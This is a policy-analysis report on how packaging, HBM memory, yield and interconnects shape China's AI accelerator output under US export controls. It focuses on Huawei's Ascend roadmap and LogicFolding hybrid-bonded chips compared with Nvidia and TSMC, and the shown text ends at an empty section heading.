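# Monitoring chip packaging, memory and interconnects to limit China's AI chip production

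## How an AI chip is put together and where US export controls apply

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's B300 or Huawei's Ascend 950, is a packaged chip that runs AI workloads. The package contains logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of fast memory, which supply them with data. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Data centres link thousands of accelerators into one system.

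Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI accelerators and the machines for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they try to gain output and performance in later steps by putting more silicon into each package, building their own memory stacks and wiring more chips together. The way an accelerator is put together affects how much they can gain from these steps and whether anyone outside China could monitor or restrict the work.

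Chip manufacturing has a front end, which makes circuits on wafers, and a back end, which cuts the wafers into dies, then stacks, joins, packages and tests them. For decades chip companies treated the back end as routine and outsourced it, but AI chips have made parts of it as hard to obtain as the silicon.

### From wafer to data centre

Production of Nvidia's B300 begins at TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to its customers' designs). TSMC coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the material beneath, and repeats this for each layer. The lithography machine that projects the pattern can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, so no single die can be larger. The B300 uses two logic dies of about that size.

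Large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects land at random with density D, the yield (the share of dies that work) is roughly e^(−DA) for dies of area A, so it falls exponentially as dies grow. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI hardware production, gives the example of a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip and would yield about 12% on an 800 mm² die. Designers can still sell some faulty dies by switching off the defective part, but large dies continue to yield less than small ones, especially on a less mature process.

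TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic manufacturing, by Epoch AI's estimate. The main Chinese foundry is SMIC, which James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Huawei is also expanding factories of its own, The Decoder reported. (Labels such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" once referred to a physical dimension on the chip. They now just rank generations of process, with smaller numbers for denser transistors.)

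Other factories make the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is a vertical stack of DRAM dies, the same basic type of memory used in ordinary computers. A B300 carries 288 GB of HBM in eight stacks. To build a stack, the manufacturer etches deep holes through each die and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. It then grinds the wafers down to tens of microns, cuts out the dies and joins them one on top of another with tiny bumps of solder. HBM production therefore requires a front end to make the DRAM wafers and a difficult back end to stack the dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. In China, CXMT and the smaller XMC are only starting to produce it in quantity.

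The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that in most designs contains dense copper wiring and no transistors. They are a fraction of a millimetre to a few millimetres apart, connected by thousands of short wires, more than an ordinary circuit board could fit. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's version of this process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The interposer and its dies are then mounted on a substrate, a small laminated board that spreads the fine connections far enough apart for a normal circuit board. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are major substrate makers, and Shennan Circuits of China also makes substrates.

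TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, but packaging is a much broader business, and China is strong in it. Companies that package and test chips for others are called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, followed by China's JCET, according to The Edge Singapore. Tongfu and Huatian are the other big Chinese OSATs. The same article cites a US industry association's figure of 38% for China's share of the world market in assembly, testing and packaging. That figure covers packaging of every kind, most of it far simpler than what an accelerator needs, so it is better evidence that China has experience and factory space than that it can match CoWoS.

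Engineers test the logic dies while they are still on the wafer, the memory stacks before assembly and the whole package afterwards. The early tests matter because a bad die found only after assembly ruins the good dies packaged with it. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States lead in test machines, and Chinese suppliers such as Changchuan compete with them mostly in less demanding work.

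The finished accelerator goes onto a server board with processors, power supplies and cooling, and the boards go into racks. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this assembly for Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's rack joins 72 B300s into one scale-up domain, the group of accelerators connected by a system's fastest network. Each chip can send 900 GB of data a second to others in the rack, but only 100 GB a second beyond it. Huawei designs its own racks and networks, and its scale-up domains are much larger than Nvidia's.

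Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. So a cut in the supply of logic dies takes around four months to reduce shipments of finished chips, and longer if the manufacturer has parts in storage.

### What the equipment limits are

Export controls have their greatest effect on lithography. The finest detail a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines and has never been allowed to ship them to China; it may sell only older DUV systems there, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains.

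A foundry can still print fine features with DUV by multipatterning, which splits the pattern for one layer over several slightly offset exposures so that lines end up closer together than a single exposure could place them. Each extra exposure takes machine time, adds etching and deposition steps, and must align with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. As a result, each machine processes fewer wafers, and there are more opportunities for defects on each wafer.

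SMIC has advanced further without EUV than many people expected. In late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Its report *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) confirmed that SMIC had made the chip without EUV on N+3, an improved version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process. TechInsights also found that N+3 is still clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, did its own teardown and compared N+3 with N6, a TSMC process of similar density. It found that SMIC needed far more aggressive multipatterning to reach that density, and that N+3 is more expensive and less mature than N6.

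Nvidia's Rubin generation uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5–7 nm-class processes until at least the end of the decade. That forecast depends on the judgement that China's own advanced lithography machines will not arrive before 2030, which seems reasonable but needs to be revisited every year.

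Export controls are much looser on the back end. The December 2024 controls added equipment for HBM, DRAM and advanced packaging to the list of restricted tools, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, but they cover only some packaging equipment. Epoch AI reviewed the tools for hybrid bonding, a method of joining dies directly, copper to copper, without solder. It found that the controls cover the machines that fill TSVs with copper and some of those that etch the holes (Lam Research's but not Tokyo Electron's). Wafer grinders face limited restrictions. The bonding machines themselves, the dicing saws and the inspection tools are unrestricted, so a Chinese company that wants to stack dies can import most of the equipment it needs.

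### What decides how many accelerators come out

An accelerator needs all of its parts at once, so the scarcest part sets the output:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per package), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and packaging capacity

The number of accelerators a company can make depends on both how many dies it has and how many go into each package. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two. If Huawei had put all the dies into 910Cs, it would have had enough for 1.45 million accelerators rather than 1.85 million.

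An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose an accelerator needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. In one year, its manufacturer has 1,000,000 good logic dies, 1,600,000 stacks and the capacity to assemble 300,000 packages, and 90% of the packages it assembles work.

| Situation | Packages the logic allows | Packages the memory allows | Packaging capacity | Finished accelerators |
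|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Memory supply doubles | 500,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| Packaging capacity doubles too | 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Memory grows by half again | 500,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |

Memory limits output at the start, but doubling it raises output by only half because packaging capacity then becomes the limit. By the last row, logic is the limit, and more memory would not raise output. Extra logic dies would not have raised output in any of the earlier rows. An export control therefore has no effect on output if it restricts a part that is already plentiful, and a control on the scarcest part stops limiting output once another part becomes scarcer.

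Packaging yield differs from the other yields because it affects every component in the package. In the first row, 20,000 packages fail, which wastes 40,000 good dies and 160,000 good memory stacks. As packages grow to hold more silicon, each failure wastes more of it.

The rule is based on the number of chips, but chips vary a lot in computing power, so analysts often convert output into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the on-paper processing power of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, with less than 4% as much combined computing power.

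Until recently, logic production constrained the big American chip designers less than packaging and memory did. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch AI inferred chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, calculated how much of each component those chips contained, and compared the totals with an estimated supply of roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers, $31.6 billion of HBM and a little over 3 million logic wafers at 3–5 nm. It adjusted the supply figures for the weeks between making a component and shipping the chip. Many of the inputs are guesses within a range, but they would have to be very wrong to close the gap between 12% and 90%.

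AI chip designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS purchases does not prove scarcity, because they are almost the only buyers and would take most of the supply even in a glut. Other evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion that packaging and memory were the real limits. Phones and PCs use most of the advanced logic, so an AI company that wants more wafers can outbid their makers, whereas more HBM has to wait for new production lines. The memory makers had also effectively sold out.

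The limit has since moved, much as in the invented example. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded, the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to roughly 80–85%, and memory became the constraint. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and logic supply to tighten as AI chips move to 3 nm. Logic showed signs of tightening by July 2026, when Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that TSMC was short of both advanced logic and CoWoS capacity.

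None of this applies directly to China, whose designers mostly have to rely on SMIC for logic. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, named HBM as Huawei's bottleneck. The Decoder reported that they expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year and 80,000 by 2027, and even part of that capacity would be enough for millions of Ascend chips a year. Epoch AI also identified memory as the main constraint in a 2026 analysis. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify foundry capacity instead, but they compare it with Chinese firms' design ability, not with memory. James reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes SMIC's older processes.

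The two views can be reconciled. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators use a lower-bandwidth memory in place of HBM. HBM supply doesn't limit production of those chips, so SMIC's wafer supply matters more. Memory is therefore probably the tighter limit on China's best accelerators, while a company willing to ship a slower one would be limited sooner by SMIC's wafer supply.

### Three kinds of oversight

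Governments can try to control China's AI chip production by licensing exports, by making companies check and report on their customers, or by physically verifying what factories make. US policy relies on licensing and, increasingly, on company checks.

Exporters must apply to BIS for a licence to send listed items to China, and for many items BIS presumes that it will refuse. Accelerators are listed under entry 3A090, which has also covered HBM since December 2024. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei and SMIC, that face separate licence requirements. The rules also cover some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, so US law can apply to a Korean memory stack.

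In November 2026 BIS extended its licence requirements to some chips that never go to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping the use of data centres in third countries to get around the controls. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that accelerators will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing above a set threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or around 760 H100s.

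Export licensing is weakest when chips are made entirely inside China. If SMIC makes the logic die, CXMT makes the memory and JCET packages them, there is no exporter to apply for a licence. BIS claims authority over some of these chips, and in May 2025 it warned that any use of Huawei's Ascend accelerators would violate US controls. But it would have difficulty checking for violations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even the Chinese companies that hold licences. In practice, licensing affects domestic Chinese production through imported tools, parts and materials.

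Company checks shift the work to firms that have information BIS lacks. A foundry knows the size of the die it is making, and a packaging company knows whether HBM is going in beside it. The US foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 uses this knowledge by requiring both to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted accelerators until they have grounds to think otherwise. Such checks depend on firms that have something to lose from breaking US law, as TSMC and Amkor do. A Chinese packaging company that already works for Huawei has much less reason to report on it. The checks are also limited legally because, under BIS's guidance on warning signs, a company's liability depends on what it knew about the end use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

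Physical verification means using inspectors, cameras or records at a factory to confirm what it produces. No government runs such a system for AI chips. Researchers who want international limits on AI development have proposed them, assuming that the countries concerned have agreed to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that key manufacturers register their production sites with a central verifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that monitoring begin with HBM production, logic die fabrication and later steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly.

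The proposals argue that monitoring is feasible because production depends on a few companies: ASML for EUV machines, TSMC for most advanced logic and packaging, and three firms for HBM. This argument is good for today's leading accelerators but weaker for Chinese ones, which don't need EUV machines, TSMC or the three memory makers if SMIC, CXMT and Chinese packaging firms can do the work. SMIC does still rely on imported DUV machines. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that China has an emerging domestic supply chain, but still judges that monitoring existing production is quite feasible.

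The main US controls so far:

- October 2022: advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment
- October 2023: chips just below the 2022 thresholds and further equipment
- December 2024: HBM and equipment for HBM, DRAM and advanced packaging
- January 2025: due diligence by foundries and packaging companies
- November 2026: remote access to accelerators and exports to five more countries

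## Huawei's Ascend chips: more silicon in one package

A designer who cannot get smaller transistors can still get more of them by using more silicon. An accelerator's theoretical computing power depends on the product of transistor density, die size and the number of dies in the package. SMIC's N+3 process is only about half as dense as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, so an N+3 chip needs roughly twice the area to hold the same number of transistors. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese attempt to make up for lower density with more silicon. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and the 950, which followed in 2026, each join two logic dies in one package.

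Extra silicon is an imperfect substitute for better silicon because it takes more wafers, usually draws more power than the same number of newer transistors, and has more area where defects can occur.

### Why the newer chip has smaller dies

The 910C's two logic dies measure about 665 mm² each, and the 950's measure about 400 mm² each. Huawei cut the logic silicon in each package by 40%, even though it is trying to make up for old transistors by using more silicon. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

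The yield formula, Y = exp(−area × defect density), shows roughly how much a smaller die helps. SMIC does not publish its defect density, but at an illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², the 910C's die would yield exp(−6.65 × 0.2), or about 26%, and the 950's would yield exp(−4.00 × 0.2), or about 45%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer.

| Illustration at 0.2 defects per cm² | 910C die | 950 die |
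|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer, ignoring losses at the edge | 106 | 177 |
| Good dies per wafer | 28 | 79 |
| Two-die packages per wafer | 14 | 39 |
| Working silicon per wafer | 18,600 mm² | 31,600 mm² |

Each wafer supplies almost three times as many packages. The packages are smaller, but the wafer still provides 70% more working silicon. The advantage grows as defects become more common. Epoch AI's phone-chip example implies about 0.26 defects per cm². At that rate, 18% of the larger Ascend dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Selling partly faulty dies would raise all these figures somewhat.

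This lowered performance. The 950 delivers 2 PFLOPS (quadrillion operations a second) with 4-bit numbers and 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, about half the 8-bit figure of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that a 910C counts for roughly 0.8 H100-equivalents and a 950 for only 0.5. The real drop is smaller, because the 910C does not natively support 8-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI scores it on 16-bit work. Huawei also used some of the 950's area for hardware that supports the programming model Nvidia's software uses, which should make the chip easier to program but doesn't raise its peak speed.

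The 950 comes in two versions, which use the same logic die but different memory. A purported photograph of one version shows two compute dies in the middle with what appear to be input-output dies on either side. Putting the input-output circuits on separate dies leaves more room for arithmetic on each compute die, and Nvidia does the same in Rubin.

### How losses compound in assembly

Splitting a processor into smaller dies helps only if the manufacturer tests them before joining them. At 0.2 defects per cm², two untested 400 mm² dies would both work 20% of the time, the same yield as a single 800 mm² die. With testing, the manufacturer can discard the bad dies and join only good ones.

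Assembly causes further losses. If a package has n parts and each survives assembly with probability p, the package works with probability pⁿ. A 910C has around ten main parts: two logic dies and about eight memory stacks, based on Patel and colleagues' calculation that 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs. If each part has a 99% chance of surviving, 90% of packages work. With a 98% chance, 82% work, and with a 95% chance, 60% do. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% in its estimate of Huawei's 910C production, which corresponds to a little under 98% for each part.

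A success rate per part that is acceptable for a ten-part package can be too low for a larger one. If a package has twenty parts and each is attached successfully 98% of the time, only about two in three packages work, and each failure destroys twice as many tested components as in a ten-part package. (This assumes failures are independent. In practice, a warped interposer can ruin several connections at once, but yield still falls as parts are added.) A company that uses bigger packages to compensate for weaker transistors therefore has to improve its assembly just to maintain its current yield.

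### Where the 910C's parts came from

TechInsights, the firm that confirmed SMIC's N+3 process, opened several samples of the 910C and found foreign logic dies and memory, so the chip doesn't show that China can already make a large, modern accelerator by itself. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC made the logic dies and that the memory was an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* identifies the memory as HBM2E and adds that both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020.

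According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling the chips involved. Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies through an intermediary, and Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 control took effect.

A handful of samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained foreign parts. SMIC also made Ascend dies, but Patel and colleagues said its yields were poor on dies of this size. They also said SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone chips made better business sense. In September 2025 they expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. The 910C is therefore good evidence that Huawei can design a large two-die accelerator and get it assembled in volume. It is weak evidence that China can make the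 parts, and the 950 is a better test of whether it can.

### A roadmap built on packaging

Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the Ascend 970 in late 2028, which would make the 970 four times as fast as the 950. The 960 stays on N+3, and the 970 probably moves to SMIC's next process, N+4, which Epoch AI expects to be only about 20% denser. That would leave a further 3.3-fold increase, approximately, to come from other sources. Epoch AI concludes that most of the remaining gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package or both, and it describes the plan as "largely a packaging roadmap".

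Even the 20% will be hard to get. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030, estimates that N+4 could raise density from 113 to 138 million transistors per mm², roughly the level of TSMC's 5 nm process. To get there, SMIC would have to remove one of the five wiring tracks that cross each row of transistors, bring transistors of opposite type closer together, tighten gate spacing from 57 to 54 nm and use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. Each change is plausible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be harder and take longer than SMIC's last step.

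If Huawei got the whole remaining factor of 3.3 from extra area, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in the 950. That is nearly seven dies of 400 mm², or a little over three of the largest dies that a lithography machine can expose. This is an upper bound, because some of the gain could come from higher clock speeds, better arithmetic units or more power. Still, Huawei's suppliers may have to build a package with many more parts than the ten in a 910C, once the memory has grown to match. TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in 2026 have an area of 5.5 maximum-size dies, about 4,700 mm², so a package like this is feasible for the best packager in the world. It is much less certain whether Chinese firms can make one at a good yield by 2028.

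### Stacking logic instead of spreading it out

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack circuits vertically, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, defines it in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) as dividing digital, analogue and memory circuits across vertically stacked layers of working transistors. The paper gives the Ascend 990, around 2030, as the first accelerator to use LogicFolding. Huawei plans to use it in phone chips before then.

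Chipmakers have stacked silicon for years, but they usually put a complete block, such as a cache, on one die and a complete processor on another. LogicFolding splits a single processor core between two layers. The speed of a core depends on its slowest path, the longest chain of gates and wires that a signal must cross in one clock cycle. Much of that delay is in the wires. If half of a path sits directly above the other half, the signal can travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the die. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the amplifiers that keep a signal sharp along a long wire, which saves space and power.

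This requires an enormous number of vertical connections. The solder bumps in an HBM stack are tens of micrometres apart, which allows a few hundred per square millimetre. Hybrid bonding, which uses no solder, allows far more. Huawei's first version has connections 1.5 micrometres apart, enough for about 440,000 per square millimetre. In outline, the process works like this:

1. A foundry makes two wafers, one for each layer. In the wafer that will sit at the bottom it etches TSVs and fills them with copper, so that power and signals can reach the layer above.
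2. It covers the face of each wafer with insulating material and tiny copper pads, then polishes the surface until it is almost perfectly flat. A single dust particle can hold the surfaces apart and ruin many connections.
3. A bonding machine turns one wafer over, lines up its pads with those on the other wafer and presses the two together. The insulating surfaces stick, and heating then makes the copper pads expand and fuse.
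4. Grinding machines thin the bottom wafer from behind until the TSVs are exposed, and the manufacturer adds the contacts that will connect them to the package.
5. Saws cut the bonded pair into two-layer chips, which the manufacturer tests and packages.

Alignment is difficult because the pads are small. He gives a tolerance of less than 0.5 micrometres, which has to hold across a 300 mm wafer. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, so if one wafer is just over one degree warmer than the other, the pads at the edge will be misaligned by 0.5 micrometres. Wafers also bow after processing. Transistors on wafers from different batches switch at slightly different speeds, which he lists as an open problem because a signal that crosses between layers has to arrive on time in both.

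The effect of stacking on yield depends on whether the manufacturer bonds whole wafers or individual dies. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer cannot choose which dies are paired, so a good die on one wafer may land on a bad one. Epoch AI calculates that both dies would work in about half of the stacks made from its example phone chip, but in only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Die-to-wafer bonding places tested dies one at a time, which lets the manufacturer avoid pairing good dies with bad ones, but it is slower and makes fine alignment harder.

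Huawei has chosen wafer-to-wafer bonding. In TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, B. W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, attributes the choice to export controls. Yang says die-to-wafer machines face strict US, Dutch and Japanese limits, while wafer-to-wafer machines, where the Austrian company EV Group leads, are easier to get. But Epoch AI lists both kinds as uncontrolled. If that is right, the very fine spacing of Huawei's connections probably explains the choice better.

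Stacking makes heat worse because two layers produce it over the footprint of one, and the layer further from the cooler has to shed its heat through the other. Huawei is starting with phones partly because a phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. Phone dies are also small, which helps yield, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, which gives its partners plenty of practice.

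### The first folded chip

Huawei launched the first LogicFolding product, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, in autumn 2026. Huawei claims the chip has 55% higher transistor density than its predecessor, with no change in process. It also claims that, at equal performance, the AI unit uses 66% less power, the graphics unit 58% less and the fast processor cores 41% less (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

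Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware channel, has since had a laboratory slice through the Kirin 9050 Pro. According to Bùi's summary, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, copper-to-copper hybrid bonding joins the chip's two dies. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits and appears to use N+3, while the lower die holds cache and input-output circuits and appears to use the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 TSVs pass through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

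So the chip uses real hybrid bonding in a product on sale, but it stacks less logic than the name suggests. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die for years. Huawei's version has much denser connections, and each major block spans both dies, with a core's caches directly beneath the circuits that read from them. That is a real advance on a plain cache die. It is still an easier job than splitting the arithmetic itself over two layers, because cache runs cooler and designers can build in spare rows to replace faulty ones. (Downing's article also covers a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents. If so, a company with full access to TSMC sees some value in the idea.)

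He reports a rise in density from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm², whereas Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113 million. The figures differ because he divides two transistors by the area of the smallest repeating unit in a row, while Ahmad and Wagner use a weighted mix of two common circuits, which is closer to what a real design contains. Putting their measurements into his formula gives 154 million. Huawei's 238 million also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both layers gives 119 million per mm² of silicon, less than the flat chip's 155 million.

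LogicFolding makes chips faster and more compact but does not get more transistors out of a wafer. The two dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro measure about 121 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Together they use about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. A folded Ascend would likewise need more wafer area per package, which is a serious drawback for a country short of advanced wafers, though SMIC could make some of the dies on an older process.

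Evidence on yield is thin. He gives a figure of nearly 100% "with smart redundancy", meaning spare connections that take over from failed ones, but this seems to refer to the bonding rather than finished chips. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports one commentator's guess that overall yield may still be low, since Huawei puts the chip only in the most expensive Mate 90 phones, though Huawei might also do that for marketing reasons.

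He addressed the heat objection in a September 2026 paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. According to the abstract, in ChinaXiv's *韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026), most of a chip's energy goes into moving signals, so shorter wires should make a folded chip cooler. The measured power savings support this for a phone. Much of the saving comes from lower voltage. TechSoda reports that the new chip needs 0.9 volts for the same performance the old one reached at 1.1. Switching power rises with the square of voltage, so that drop alone would cut it by a third. However, an accelerator's owner is unlikely to accept equal performance, because data centres run these chips as hard as their cooling allows. A designer who uses the shorter wires to gain speed loses much of the power saving.

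### What Chinese firms had already bonded

Huawei's partners could build on existing Chinese experience with hybrid bonding. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, has used the technique for years in a design called Xtacking. It makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then bonds the wafers face to face. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* cites a 2022 YMTC chip as evidence that China was using packaging to innovate. YMTC's experience helps with polishing, alignment and inspection. Epoch AI points out that it helps less with heat and yield, because flash memory runs cool and tolerates defects.

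Equipment is also reaching Chinese factories. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in die-to-wafer bonders, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. The figures do not show who bought the machines or what for. Chinese suppliers are developing substitutes, and Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

Epoch AI argues that Huawei can make two-layer chips with tools outside US controls, and that the controlled tools, mainly those for TSVs, become important when it moves to three or more layers. The Kirin teardown weakens this argument, because a two-layer chip with 80,000 TSVs already requires machines to etch and fill them. Huawei's suppliers must therefore have such machines, whether they imported them before the controls, bought them from companies the controls do not reach, or got them from Chinese makers.

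Some in China's chip industry go further and claim that 14 nm logic stacked with 18 nm DRAM could rival much newer accelerators. Part of the reasoning is sound. To generate text with a language model, a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and it sits idle much of the time until they arrive. DRAM bonded across the whole face of a logic die could supply data much faster than memory at its edges, and moving the data would take less energy. A chip made on an old process but with very fast memory could therefore compete with a newer chip at generating text.

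Stacking memory doesn't increase computing power, though. A 14 nm process fits only about a third as many transistors into a given area as N+3, and training a model or reading a long prompt depends much more on computing power. DRAM also loses its stored data faster when hot, which is a problem if it sits on top of a busy accelerator.

The closest Chinese precedent is the Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency mining chip that bonds DRAM to logic. CSIS calls it one of the most concerning cases of a Chinese company using packaging to get around US restrictions. The design suits this kind of mining unusually well because the task is simple, repetitive and limited mainly by memory speed. The X4 shows that Chinese designers can get DRAM bonded to logic in a commercial product, but not that an accelerator built on 14 nm logic can match a modern one. That claim should be treated as a proposal until someone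 publishes measurements from such an accelerator.

### Nvidia can do the same with better transistors

Nvidia and TSMC, which have access to EUV machines, also use large packages and stacked dies. EUV lets them fit more transistors on the same area of silicon, so each die or layer they add to a package brings a larger gain.

| | Huawei and SMIC | Nvidia and TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm², one layer, 2026 | 113 million (N+3) | 224 million (N3P, for Rubin) |
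| Transistors per mm² of footprint, 2028 | about 137 million (Ascend 970, one layer) | over 500 million (Feynman, two layers) |
| First accelerator with stacked logic | Ascend 990, 2030 | Feynman, 2028 |
| Peak 4-bit performance per chip | 2 PFLOPS (Ascend 950) | 13.5 PFLOPS (B300) |

The figures come from Epoch AI. Feynman is the Nvidia generation planned to follow Rubin, and the 500 million estimate assumes that both of its layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, which Nvidia has not confirmed. If the lower layer uses an older process, Feynman's advantage over the Ascend 970 will be smaller than the nearly fourfold gap in the table, though still large.

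Package sizes are growing just as quickly. TSMC plans to expand its packages about two and a half times, from 5.5 maximum-size dies in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Huawei could quadruple its own chip by 2028 and still fall further behind. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's lead in peak performance per chip will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027, and that the Ascend 970 will be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024. On that schedule, Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

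Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, and got 460 million transistors per mm² in 2026. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million on the same basis. Ahmad and Wagner also found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on one watt than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 does on 4.5 watts. Apple's better design explains part of the gap, but much of it comes from the manufacturing process, and stacking can recover only some of that.

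Nvidia's advantage is largest in peak arithmetic. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, moves 4 terabytes a second to and from memory, half the B300's 8. If the Huawei chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 about $40,000, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. In practice, Nvidia's more mature software widens its advantage again.

This objection is strong against the claim that packaging will let China catch up, but weaker against the claim that it will let China make much better chips than it does now. A company that ships something close to a B200 in 2028, without EUV, will have passed the performance level that the US now tries to keep out of China through export controls, even if Nvidia is by then selling something far faster.

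### Huawei's own case

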